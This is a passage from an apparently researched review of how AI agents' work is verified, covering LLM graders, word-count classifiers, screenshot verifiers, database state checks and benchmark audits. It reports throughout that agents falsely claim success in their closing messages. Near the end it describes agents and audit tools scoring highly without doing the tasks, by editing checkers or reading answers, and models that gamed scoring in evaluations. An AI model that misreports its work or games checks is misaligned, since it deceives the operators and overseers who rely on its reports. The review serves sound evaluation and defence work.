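Advani's explanation is that graders treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. In three of the graders, average suspicion was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that used the language of completion than for those that used the language of failure.

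Wording probably explains only part of the problem. Removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, which is still poor. When GPT-4o rewrote the final messages of some honest failures as confident claims of success, without changing the tool calls, two graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdicts in only 11 of 45 cases. Graders were still more suspicious of honest failures when the prompt hid everything the agent had said, so they must also have been reacting to something in the tool records, perhaps a call that transferred the customer to a human.

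On AppWorld, three graders read only the sequence of API calls, and the best AUROC was 0.537. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because all 200 agents had failed and half had admitted it. The AUROC therefore measures only whether graders were more suspicious of the agents that had claimed success. Advani suggests that the graders took a long sequence of calls as a sign that the agent had finished, but this explanation fits only some of the tasks. Agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure on the hardest tasks (51 against 34 on average), but fewer on the easiest (23 against 37).

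### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which count the words and word pairs in a run, give less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learn which ones predict a false success. One of these classifiers, using only the agent's final message, had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not in the training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

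Advani picked out the false successes by their wording, so a classifier that reads the same wording may just learn the selection rule. In one of Advani's three checks for this, removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, though the classifier could still use related phrases. In another, training on everything except the final message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the final message alone. This is better evidence because the labels did not depend on the earlier text, but both figures come from an easier test in which the same tasks could appear in training.

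The third check used AppWorld, where the labels come from the status field and the classifier sees only the names of API calls. The classifier's AUROC there was 0.95, so it can't have been copying a rule about wording. But its task, like the graders', was to separate false successes from honest failures. So it predicts whether a failing agent will claim success, which is of limited use to a shop that doesn't yet know which runs failed.

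The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the business they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting brought the simplest classifier back up to 0.83 but made a more complex one worse. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models. None of the classifiers checks the company's data, so they may miss false reports from an agent that changes its phrasing.

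Advani also reports that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best grader for the same amount of human review, but the figures for the two methods are not comparable. If people read the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the grader finds 13%. The precision Advani gives for each method implies that about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier were false successes, against about 45% for the grader. At 45%, even a perfect detector could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the runs. The AUROC comparison (0.83 against 0.64) does not have this problem, because AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes.

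### The low rate in telecom

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. The customer may therefore immediately correct an agent that wrongly says it has fixed a fault, leading the agent to try again or admit failure.

That explanation is plausible, but tau2-bench has only one setting of this kind, and the customer's access is not its only difference from the other two. Its tasks include finding faults in devices, which may end more often in a handover. The text patterns may also count fewer cases there, because many of them concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, and a false claim that a phone is working again might not match any. Advani draws no conclusion about the cause. A proper test would run the same tasks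 with and without the customer's ability to check.

### Checking each step

Reviewing runs turn by turn did not help Advani's graders, but a similar method worked well in a simpler setting. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk whose written procedure was to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm that the item is eligible, refund the authorized amount, and tell the customer only what the records support. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run, for example by skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount.

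Each faulty run has a correct twin, so comparing how often the grader rejects each shows whether it is reacting to the fault. Mohammadi subtracts the share of correct twins rejected from the share of faulty runs rejected, which amounts to a Youden index for matched pairs. Qwen2.5-14B, reading only the customer's request and the final reply, rejected between 34% and 76% of runs with each of the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It rejected the correct twins equally often, so the difference was zero. It could not have done better, because it read the same text in both cases.

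When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it rejected all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference in rejection rate between faulty runs and their twins fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a high detection rate but no practical value, because it rejected 397 of the 400 runs, including nearly all the correct ones.

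The step-checking grader was bad at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to each of 50 correct runs. The grader caught an apology with a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises in only one of 42 runs. In one run, it accepted "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the records didn't mention a subscription.

The step-checking grader also did worse on failures that nobody had planted. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 refund-desk cases itself, and a program found faults in 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking grader rejected only 6 of the 13, along with 4 of the other 47. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the case were resolved, much like the false successes in Advani's data. The grader that saw only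 the reply caught 11 of the 13 but also rejected 18 of the 47.

### A grader whose warnings went unused

A system can also miss failures because it ignores its grader. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used test conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore to study a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failed.

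The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the grader's scores. The grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with order confirmation. Its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), and 113 of those 114 problems were listed under brand voice.

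The zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the grader could detect defects. The notes may not have been very accurate either, since Zhang, Wang and Lei did not measure the grader's false-alarm rate. Two people read 80 of the conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found defects in 9 (11%) and the other in 15 (19%), while the grader had written notes in 57% of the conversations it graded. If the two samples are similar, either the people missed many defects or many of the notes were wrong.

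### A final check that reads eight messages

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a better result on tau2-bench with a verifier that cost less than one cent per run. In the shop tasks, the verifier rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%).

This verifier was a language-model grader with no access to the shop's database. After each run, the same model that had acted as the agent read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters. If its answer contained the word "INCOMPLETE", the run counted as a rejection.

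The grader's ρ+ was 0.39 and its ρ− was 0.17, so J was 0.43, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.72. It did better than Advani's graders despite seeing much less, probably because its test was easier. The 137 failures included runs in which the agent admitted that it couldn't help, which is often obvious from the last few messages. Advani's main test excluded such runs.

The check let through 130 runs, of which 76 were correct, raising precision from 40% to 58%. That may be enough to decide which runs a person should review, but a shop that paid for every accepted refund would still pay for many failures. Rejection also comes too late to prevent harm, because a wrong refund stays in place until someone reverses it.

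### Correcting a measured success rate

A company that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them with s = (accepted share − ρ+)/J, where s is the agent's true success rate. In the earlier example, with ρ+ = 0.20 and ρ− = 0.10, this turned an accepted share of 0.41 into 0.30. But dividing by J magnifies any uncertainty about the error rates. If the number of graded runs is very large, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use becomes

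variance of s = [(1 − s)² ρ+(1 − ρ+)/F + s² ρ−(1 − ρ−)/S] / J²

where F and S are the numbers of failures and successes that people have labelled. With 100 of each, the estimate in the example is 30%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. For a grader with ρ+ = 0.40 and ρ− = 0.30, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65, the margin would be about 24 points. A check that passes everything has J = 0, and the formula then has no solution. This was the case with the coffee-ordering agent, whose check would have passed the same 100 conversations whether they contained 23 defects or none.

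A more serious problem is that error rates measured on one set of runs may not hold for another. The study by Zhang, Xu and Chen allows a test of this because it includes 58 airline runs. The verifier again rejected 61% of failures (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of successes (7 of 17), compared with 17% in the shop. It accepted 26 of the 58 runs, or 45%. Correcting that figure with the shop's error rates gives (0.448 − 0.394)/0.432, or about 13%. The true success rate was 29%, so the correction turned a 16-point overestimate into a 17-point underestimate.

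Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive a formula for this error. Let ρ+ and ρ− be the rates from the labelled sample, with J calculated from them, and let r+ and r− be the rates that actually apply to the new agent. With enough data, the corrected estimate differs from the truth by

[s(ρ− − r−) + (1 − s)(r+ − ρ+)] / J

In the airline example, almost all of the error comes from the first term, because the verifier rejected successes more than twice as often as in the shop example.

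A grader's error rates can differ between agents even when the agents' names are hidden from it, because agents fail in different ways. False successes were 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. A grader that accepted 60% of false successes and 10% of all other failures would therefore have a ρ+ of about 0.17 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. A company that measured ρ+ on GPT-5.2 and applied it to the Qwen model would greatly overestimate how often the Qwen model succeeds. It could also overestimate an agent's success rate after an update that made the agent sound more confident without making it complete any more refunds.

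Longer runs may also make successes harder for graders to recognize. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three graders recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not repeat the analysis, and they note that it does not show that length caused the difference.

Comparisons between models are especially unreliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Gemma 4 31B to grade two models' answers to biology questions. The grader's J was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler also found a case in which correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates ranked the weaker model higher, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking look conclusive.

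Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample of each agent's own runs. Their method predicts the outcome of every run, partly from the grader's verdict, and corrects the average prediction using the errors people find in the sample. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. In simulations where people labelled 12% of runs, the estimate was typically off by about 2 percentage points.

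The method assumes that the human labels are correct, which is hard to ensure if people see only the conversation. The two people who read the 80 coffee-ordering conversations together found defects in 16, but agreed on only 8 of those. To label a refund reliably, they would need to check the shop's records.

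## Judging browser agents from their screenshots

A web agent usually leaves a screenshot of every page it visited, along with a record of its clicks, typing and reasoning. Screenshots are better evidence than the closing messages that misled graders of customer-service agents, because what a screenshot shows comes from the website rather than the agent. But a run can contain dozens of screenshots, and a grader has to find the few that matter, read them correctly and compare them with the request.

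*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested how well graders judge web agents. The researchers collected 1,302 runs by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks from five benchmarks. Some tasks used shopping sites and forums, and others used ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT and staff requests. Six experts in web agents labelled the runs as successes or failures. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of twelve graders, which used different combinations of prompt, model and view of the page.

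The most precise language-model grader, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had an overall precision of 69.8% and a recall, the share of successes it accepted (1 − ρ−), of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which compare the agent's answer or the state of the site with an expected result, had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the name in a full sentence.

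If a shop paid an outside operator for every run the best grader accepted, three in ten payments would be for failed runs. If it relied on rules like these instead, it would refuse to pay for 44% of the completed jobs. The errors can also mislead someone choosing between agents. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%. The rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o grader put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, so both ranked the weaker agent first.

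Precision was low partly because only about 27% of the 1,302 runs succeeded. Given that share, the best grader's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 14% of failures, which gives a Youden index of about 0.70. The rules' index is lower, about 0.52, because they miss so many successes.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The 10.7% is a share of runs scored as failures, so it can't be compared directly with the 44% of successes that rules rejected. If 27% of runs succeed, rejecting 44% of the successes makes only about 15% of all rejections wrong.

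The graders often made mistakes because they trusted the agent's reasoning. One agent, asked to buy a box of cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. Showing the grader the final page helped little. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, precision was 60.7% without any view of the page, 64.5% with the final screenshot, and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the page's text outline.

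### Choosing what the grader sees

The benchmark paper *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early grader for web agents. It gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and reported 85.3% agreement with people. Such a grader can be wrong because the decisive page may come before the screenshots it sees, and the answer may contain details that the agent invented.

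WebJudge, from Xue, Qi and colleagues' *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), is an attempt to fix both problems. A model lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and then gives a verdict based on the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It never reads the agent's final answer, so invented details there can't mislead it, but it also can't detect when an agent found the requested information and failed to report it. Xue and colleagues reported that WebJudge agreed with people about 85% of the time.

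The same researchers found that benchmark scores had overstated web agents' abilities. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager's tasks, but the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of 300 new tasks that people graded. The new tasks were also harder, so the grader accounts for only part of the gap. An agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of the old tasks and 22% of a sample of the new ones.

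### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate design from Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents.

It begins with a language model writing the criteria for success from the task alone. For the refund, the criteria might be finding the right order, selecting the right item and submitting a refund of $40. The model doesn't see the run at this stage because, in earlier versions, a model that wrote and scored the criteria together tended to fit them to what the agent had done. Earlier versions also invented requirements. When a task asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, one version also required ticket prices and web links, and failed an agent that had done what the user wanted.

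The verifier then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each, whereas WebJudge selects screenshots for the task as a whole. In an order with two $40 items, only one screenshot might show which item the agent selected. The verifier is more likely to keep that screenshot because it rates screenshots against the item criterion.

Next, the verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and actions, then with the screenshots. If the two scores conflict, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page it had read gave 2.8%. The verifier also penalises agents for claims with no basis in the screenshots and for conclusions drawn from too few pages, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after looking at only one of its divisions.

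A separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't request. For example, an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part also added the part to the shopping cart. Criteria written in advance would miss this, since nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong.

The verifier finally gives two scores. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If the shop's refund page is down and the agent reports this, it can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome. A shop deciding whether to pay needs the outcome, while a developer can use the process score to separate the agent's mistakes from the website's faults. Verifying a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes more than 60 model calls.

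### A better design or a better model

Rosset and colleagues compared the three designs' verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106. The table gives false positive rates, false negative rates and Cohen's kappa for the outcome. The researchers also tested the older designs with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

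| Grader and model | 140 runs: ρ+ | ρ− | Kappa | 106 runs: ρ+ | ρ− | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

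The newer model made the older graders stricter. They accepted far fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. As a result, kappa improved only modestly, and WebJudge's kappa fell on the 140 runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

That holds for overall agreement but only partly for false positives. In another test on the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier used older models. With GPT-4o it accepted 36% of failures, not much better than the 45% for WebVoyager's grader with the same model. With o4-mini it accepted 15%, against WebJudge's 22%. The near-zero false-positive rate therefore required both the new design and a strong model. The design's clearer benefit is that it let the verifier be strict without rejecting half of the successes.

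The results on the 140 runs are probably optimistic, because the lead author used that set to refine the prompts over 32 experiments. The 106 runs were a fresh test, but annotators labelled them both before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and the table's kappa of 0.58 uses the later labels. Against the earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had called successes. Its false positive rate was 5%, so there is much firmer evidence that it seldom accepts failures than that it recognizes successes.

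Only about one in six of the 106 runs succeeded according to the later labels, which kept the verifier's precision down despite its low false positive rate. The published figures imply that roughly 60% to 75% of the runs the verifier accepted were successes, depending on which of its repeated tests is used.

A more recent judge did better. *CUA-Universe* (2026) covers agents that combine a graphical interface with typed commands in 16 applications. Three people rescored 480 runs that its judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing the judge's scores. They found 475 full successes and five partial ones among the accepted runs, a precision of 99.0%, and 25 full successes among the rejected runs. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 after adjustment for how often the judge accepts runs. This shows that a judge can exceed 70% precision, although the result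 comes from one judge on the project's own tasks.

### Comparing actions with a correct solution

Another way to improve a grader is to ask it a narrower question. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta, simulates phone apps such as email, messages and calendars. For each task, a person records the data-changing actions the agent should take. The verifier ignores actions that only read data and tries to match each recorded action with one of the agent's.

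The verifier first checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times. Some details, such as which email the agent replied to, must be identical. For free text, a language model decides whether the agent's message is equivalent to the recorded one. The verifier also checks that the actions came in a permitted sequence and, if the task sets a time, at about the right moment. For the refund, the order, item and amount would need exact matches, and only the message to the customer would need a language model.

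The developers tested this on 450 runs that people had labelled. For comparison, they gave a plain grader all the agent's actions and the same criteria in one prompt. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grader | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| ARE verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the plain grader accepted about a third of the failures, while the ARE verifier accepted fewer than 1%. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from dividing up the work and checking most of it by exact comparison.

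The method works only when there is one correct set of actions, because it fails an agent that sends the right message through a different app. Someone also has to write the solution beforehand, which is practical for a benchmark but not for each new customer request. During training experiments, agents learned to exploit the part of the verifier that still used a language model, so the developers added a check that the agents' messages made sense.

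### A refund that no screenshot can confirm

Suppose the agent opens the $120 order, selects the right $40 item and clicks "Refund". The page changes the item's status to "Refunded", and the agent reports success. The shop's server may have saved the refund. It is also possible that the page changed its display before the server replied, the request then failed, and the agent closed the page without seeing an error.

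The screenshots, clicks and final message are the same whether or not the refund was saved, so a verifier that sees nothing else accepts both runs at the same rate. If that rate is 90%, then for this distinction ρ− is 0.10, ρ+ is 0.90 and the Youden index is zero. The Universal Verifier's matching of screenshots to criteria wouldn't help, because the screenshot for "submit a refund of $40" shows what it should in both runs. Comparing actions wouldn't help either if the verifier saw only that the agent had sent the right request.

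To get more evidence, the agent could reload the order page, which might show the item as not refunded, or a verifier with access to the shop's system could look up the refund. If neither is possible, the most accurate verdict is that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Verifiers that look further or abstain

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *VeriCUA*, a verifier that explores the application after the agent stops, writes a list of requirements and decides what to inspect for each. It can take new screenshots, read files and query databases. It checks the agent's statements and doesn't accept them as proof that a requirement is met.

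VeriCUA counts a requirement as met only if it finds evidence in lasting data, such as a saved file, because text on a screen may be an unsaved edit. It counts a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. If no essential requirement is unmet but at least one remains open, VeriCUA abstains from a verdict.

Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a grader given the final screenshot and with a program that a language model wrote to inspect the application for each task. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' own checkers supplied the correct verdicts.

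| Share of failures accepted | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot grader | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| VeriCUA, abstentions counted as rejections | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| VeriCUA, only failures it decided | about 9% | about 17% | about 8% |
| *Share of all runs VeriCUA decided* | 82% | 78% | 70% |

Counting abstentions as rejections overstates VeriCUA's performance, because failed runs count as caught even when it made no judgment. The fourth row excludes abstentions and is derived from the accuracy and recall that Sun and colleagues report. Its rates are somewhat higher but still well below those of the other methods.

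This adjustment matters more in their test of what stored data adds. VeriCUA wrongly accepted three of 41 failed phone runs whether or not it could read files and databases, so the false positive rate didn't change. But with only the screen to inspect, it decided 45% of runs, including 13 of the failures. With stored data, it decided 82%, including 32 of the failures. Its error rate on the failures it decided therefore fell from 23% to 9%, though the samples are small.

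Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes by the official checker. Excluding those 18 would lower VeriCUA's false positive rate on OSWorld from 13.9% to between 5% and 6%. The other methods' rates might fall too, since they were measured against the same checker.

Programs that read application data can also abstain. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write checkers that answer pass, fail or unknown. The checkers accepted 2% to 4% of failures after the starting data changed. All such methods need access to the data. VeriCUA had full control of the test phone, and a shop would be unlikely to give an outside operator's verifier that much control.

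Abstaining is also useful when the operator leaves out part of the record, perhaps unintentionally, by shortening a long history or by handing part of the job to a second agent and keeping only its result. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, removed evidence in these ways from runs that verifiers had judged correctly. Omitting the second agent's work turned 30.9% of the correct verdicts into wrong verdicts or abstentions, and shortening the history did the same to 20.3%. Graders that answered directly were more likely to give wrong verdicts, while those that first had to identify their evidence tended to abstain. Restoring the missing evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

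If a verifier abstains on a refund, the shop can send the case to an employee with access to the order records, but it has no reason to review a confident acceptance. A verifier could avoid all errors by abstaining on every run, but even one that abstains on 20% or 30% of runs leaves people a good deal of work.

### What agreement with people can establish

Human judgment is the right standard for what a user would accept. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a table through one website and it uses another, no database can show whether that counts as success. If a verifier's verdicts closely match human judgments on such cases, it applies about the same standard of success as people do.

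Whether people judge a run successful also depends on the instructions they receive. One of the Universal Verifier's experts reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled as successes, and rejected 8 of them under Microsoft's guidelines. In one of the 8, the agent was asked to open an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but opened one with a phone screenshot. Lù and colleagues had a second person label some of their runs, and the two labellers agreed on 89.3%. That agreement is high, but some of it may have come from both people overlooking the same detail.

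People are less reliable on facts buried in a long run. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators of the 106 runs changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. The annotator accepted its choice because it had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same list. Cases like this suggest that many of the changes were corrections, though some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment can't separate the two, but a new group could check the disputed runs without knowing which verdict came from the verifier.

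Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. With the later labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators is 0.58, close to the annotators' 0.53 with one another, but with the first labels the verifier's is 0.39 and the annotators' is 0.57. Matching human agreement would show only that the verifier can stand in for another person looking at the same evidence. Two people who see "Refunded" on the page will both accept the run, even if the shop did not save the refund.

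Labels are more informative if people can abstain. In their audit, Dong and colleagues allowed "unclear" as an answer, and 5 of the 150 runs kept that label because the available records weren't enough to decide them.

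## Checking an application's own state, and benchmarks passed without doing the work

A state check looks for the refund in the shop's database, which can usually settle what a screenshot of the word "Refunded" cannot. Suppose the $120 order contains a lamp and a kettle at $40 each, along with some smaller items, and the customer is returning the lamp. The check then works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the program copies the relevant records: the order, any earlier refunds on it, the payment and the customer's account.
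2. The agent does its work and stops.
3. The program reads the same records again.
4. It compares the two copies. There must be one new refund, of $40, for the lamp, to the card that paid for the order. Nothing else may have changed, except for what the shop's software does after every refund, such as sending a confirmation email.

If D is the set of changes the program finds, R the changes the task requires and P the harmless changes it permits, the run passes when

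R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ P

The left half fails an agent that refunded nothing or refunded the kettle instead of the lamp. The right half fails an agent that refunded the lamp but also refunded the kettle or changed the delivery address. A check with only the left half would accept that agent's run.

The program needs the copy of the records from before the agent started because the final records can look right by coincidence. If the shop had refunded the lamp last week, a program that read only the final records would accept an agent that did nothing. In a benchmark, it is easy to tell which changes the agent made because nobody else uses the simulated shop. In a live shop, employees and other customers change data all the time, so the program has to compare only the records that this task could affect.

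### Comparing programs with graders

*OpenComputer* provides programs that check the application's state for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task. The programs read the application's data from the most reliable source available, such as a saved file, a settings database or an office suite's programming interface. In a test on 120 runs, the programs' verdicts matched human verdicts on 113, while those of a language-model grader using the same checklist matched on 95. The grader selected which screenshots to view and could request more.

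The programs did better mainly because a serious mistake can be almost invisible on a crowded screen. An agent may apply formatting to the wrong selection, or type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The result looks about right in a screenshot, but in the second case a program that reads the cells finds one of them empty.

Repairs raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 runs from about 85% to 94%. The grader agreed with people on 79%, so more than half of the programs' final lead came from the repairs. To find the faults, the developers had an agent carry out 450 fairly easy tasks and compared each program's verdict with a language model's, criterion by criterion. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The program was at fault in 76 of these, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of those. The language model therefore helped find errors in the programs,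 even though graders were less accurate than the repaired programs.

The comparison also favours programs because the developers left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. In a diagram, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not detect whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. A program can check a refund more easily because the order, item and amount are in named fields.

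*OpenComputer* gives each run partial credit equal to the share of checks it passes. GPT-5.4 earned 88% of the credit but fully completed only 68% of the tasks. Under this scoring, a run that issued a $40 refund for the wrong item would earn most of the credit.

### Network traffic and service logs

A verifier without access to the database may still be able to read the messages between the browser and the website. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* does this in a corrected version of WebArena, one of the benchmarks whose rule-based checks rejected many successful runs. The browser saves each request it sends and the status code the server returns. The agent must also fill in a short form stating whether it retrieved data, changed data or only navigated, whether it succeeded, and what it found. A program compares the saved record and the form with the expected values, after converting dates,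 currencies and similar data to a common format so that "Jan" matches "January".

The form removes some false positives. In one type of task, the agent has to find data on a page, and the original check passed an agent that only opened the page. The new check fails that agent because the form shows navigation instead of retrieval. All the evidence is in files, so anyone can regrade an old run without restoring the website.

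This method would catch the failed refund whose page read "Refunded", because the server's reply would carry an error code. A success code is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the server accepted the request, not what it stored. A dishonest operator could also edit the network record, since the software that runs the agent saves it.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records kept by the services. Many of the benchmark's 300 tasks use simulated services such as email, scheduling and customer databases. These services run outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which it works) and log every request they receive. The grading scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after the agent has stopped.

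*Claw-Eval* also tests for forbidden actions, such as emailing someone without authorization or closing a support ticket while the problem remains. In 86 of the tasks, a program searches the agent's tool calls and the service logs for these actions, and one match reduces the score to zero. For the refund, a similar rule could forbid refunding any item the customer didn't name.

Ye and colleagues compared these rules with a language-model grader on more than 2,000 runs. The grader received the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It missed 12 of the 27 violations the rules had found. Given the service logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The transcript already contained the evidence, so the rules did better in this test because they were applied exactly. The logs would matter more if the transcript were incomplete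 or false.

### Full marks without doing the task

All these checks assume that the agent cannot interfere with them. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that the team's automated agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% or very close to it on six of the benchmarks. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

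In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described BenchJack, a system that automates such audits. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its score, list the weaknesses, and build a run that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The run must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

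BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. It scored above 90% even on OSWorld, which had been the hardest to exploit in the April audit. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The table combines the six classes that made the high scores possible into four groups.

| Weakness | Benchmarks with this as a main flaw | What it would mean for the refund |
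|---|---|---|
| The agent and the checker share an environment | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE | The agent can change the program that looks for the refund |
| The agent can reach the answers | WebArena, MLE-Bench | The agent can read the expected result before it starts |
| The check is too loose | WebArena, MLE-Bench | The check accepts any reply containing the word "refunded" |
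| The checker trusts or runs material that the agent controls | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld, NetArena, AgentBench | The check reads the refund's status from a file that the agent can write |

The other two classes are hidden instructions to a language-model grader and excessive permissions for the agent. Neither was a main flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task produced the near-perfect scores. Fixing hundreds of small errors would therefore have barely lowered the scores if one flaw affecting every task remained.

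Researchers had found weaknesses in benchmark scoring before. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven lacked outcome validity, meaning a pass did not reliably show that the agent had succeeded. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gave full credit to an empty submission.

The audits show what an agent could do, but they don't show that published scores are false, because an agent that does the work can also earn a high score on a seriously flawed benchmark. Some models, however, have exploited such flaws without an auditor directing them. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the software's change history. They also cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that o3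 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

### How far repairs worked

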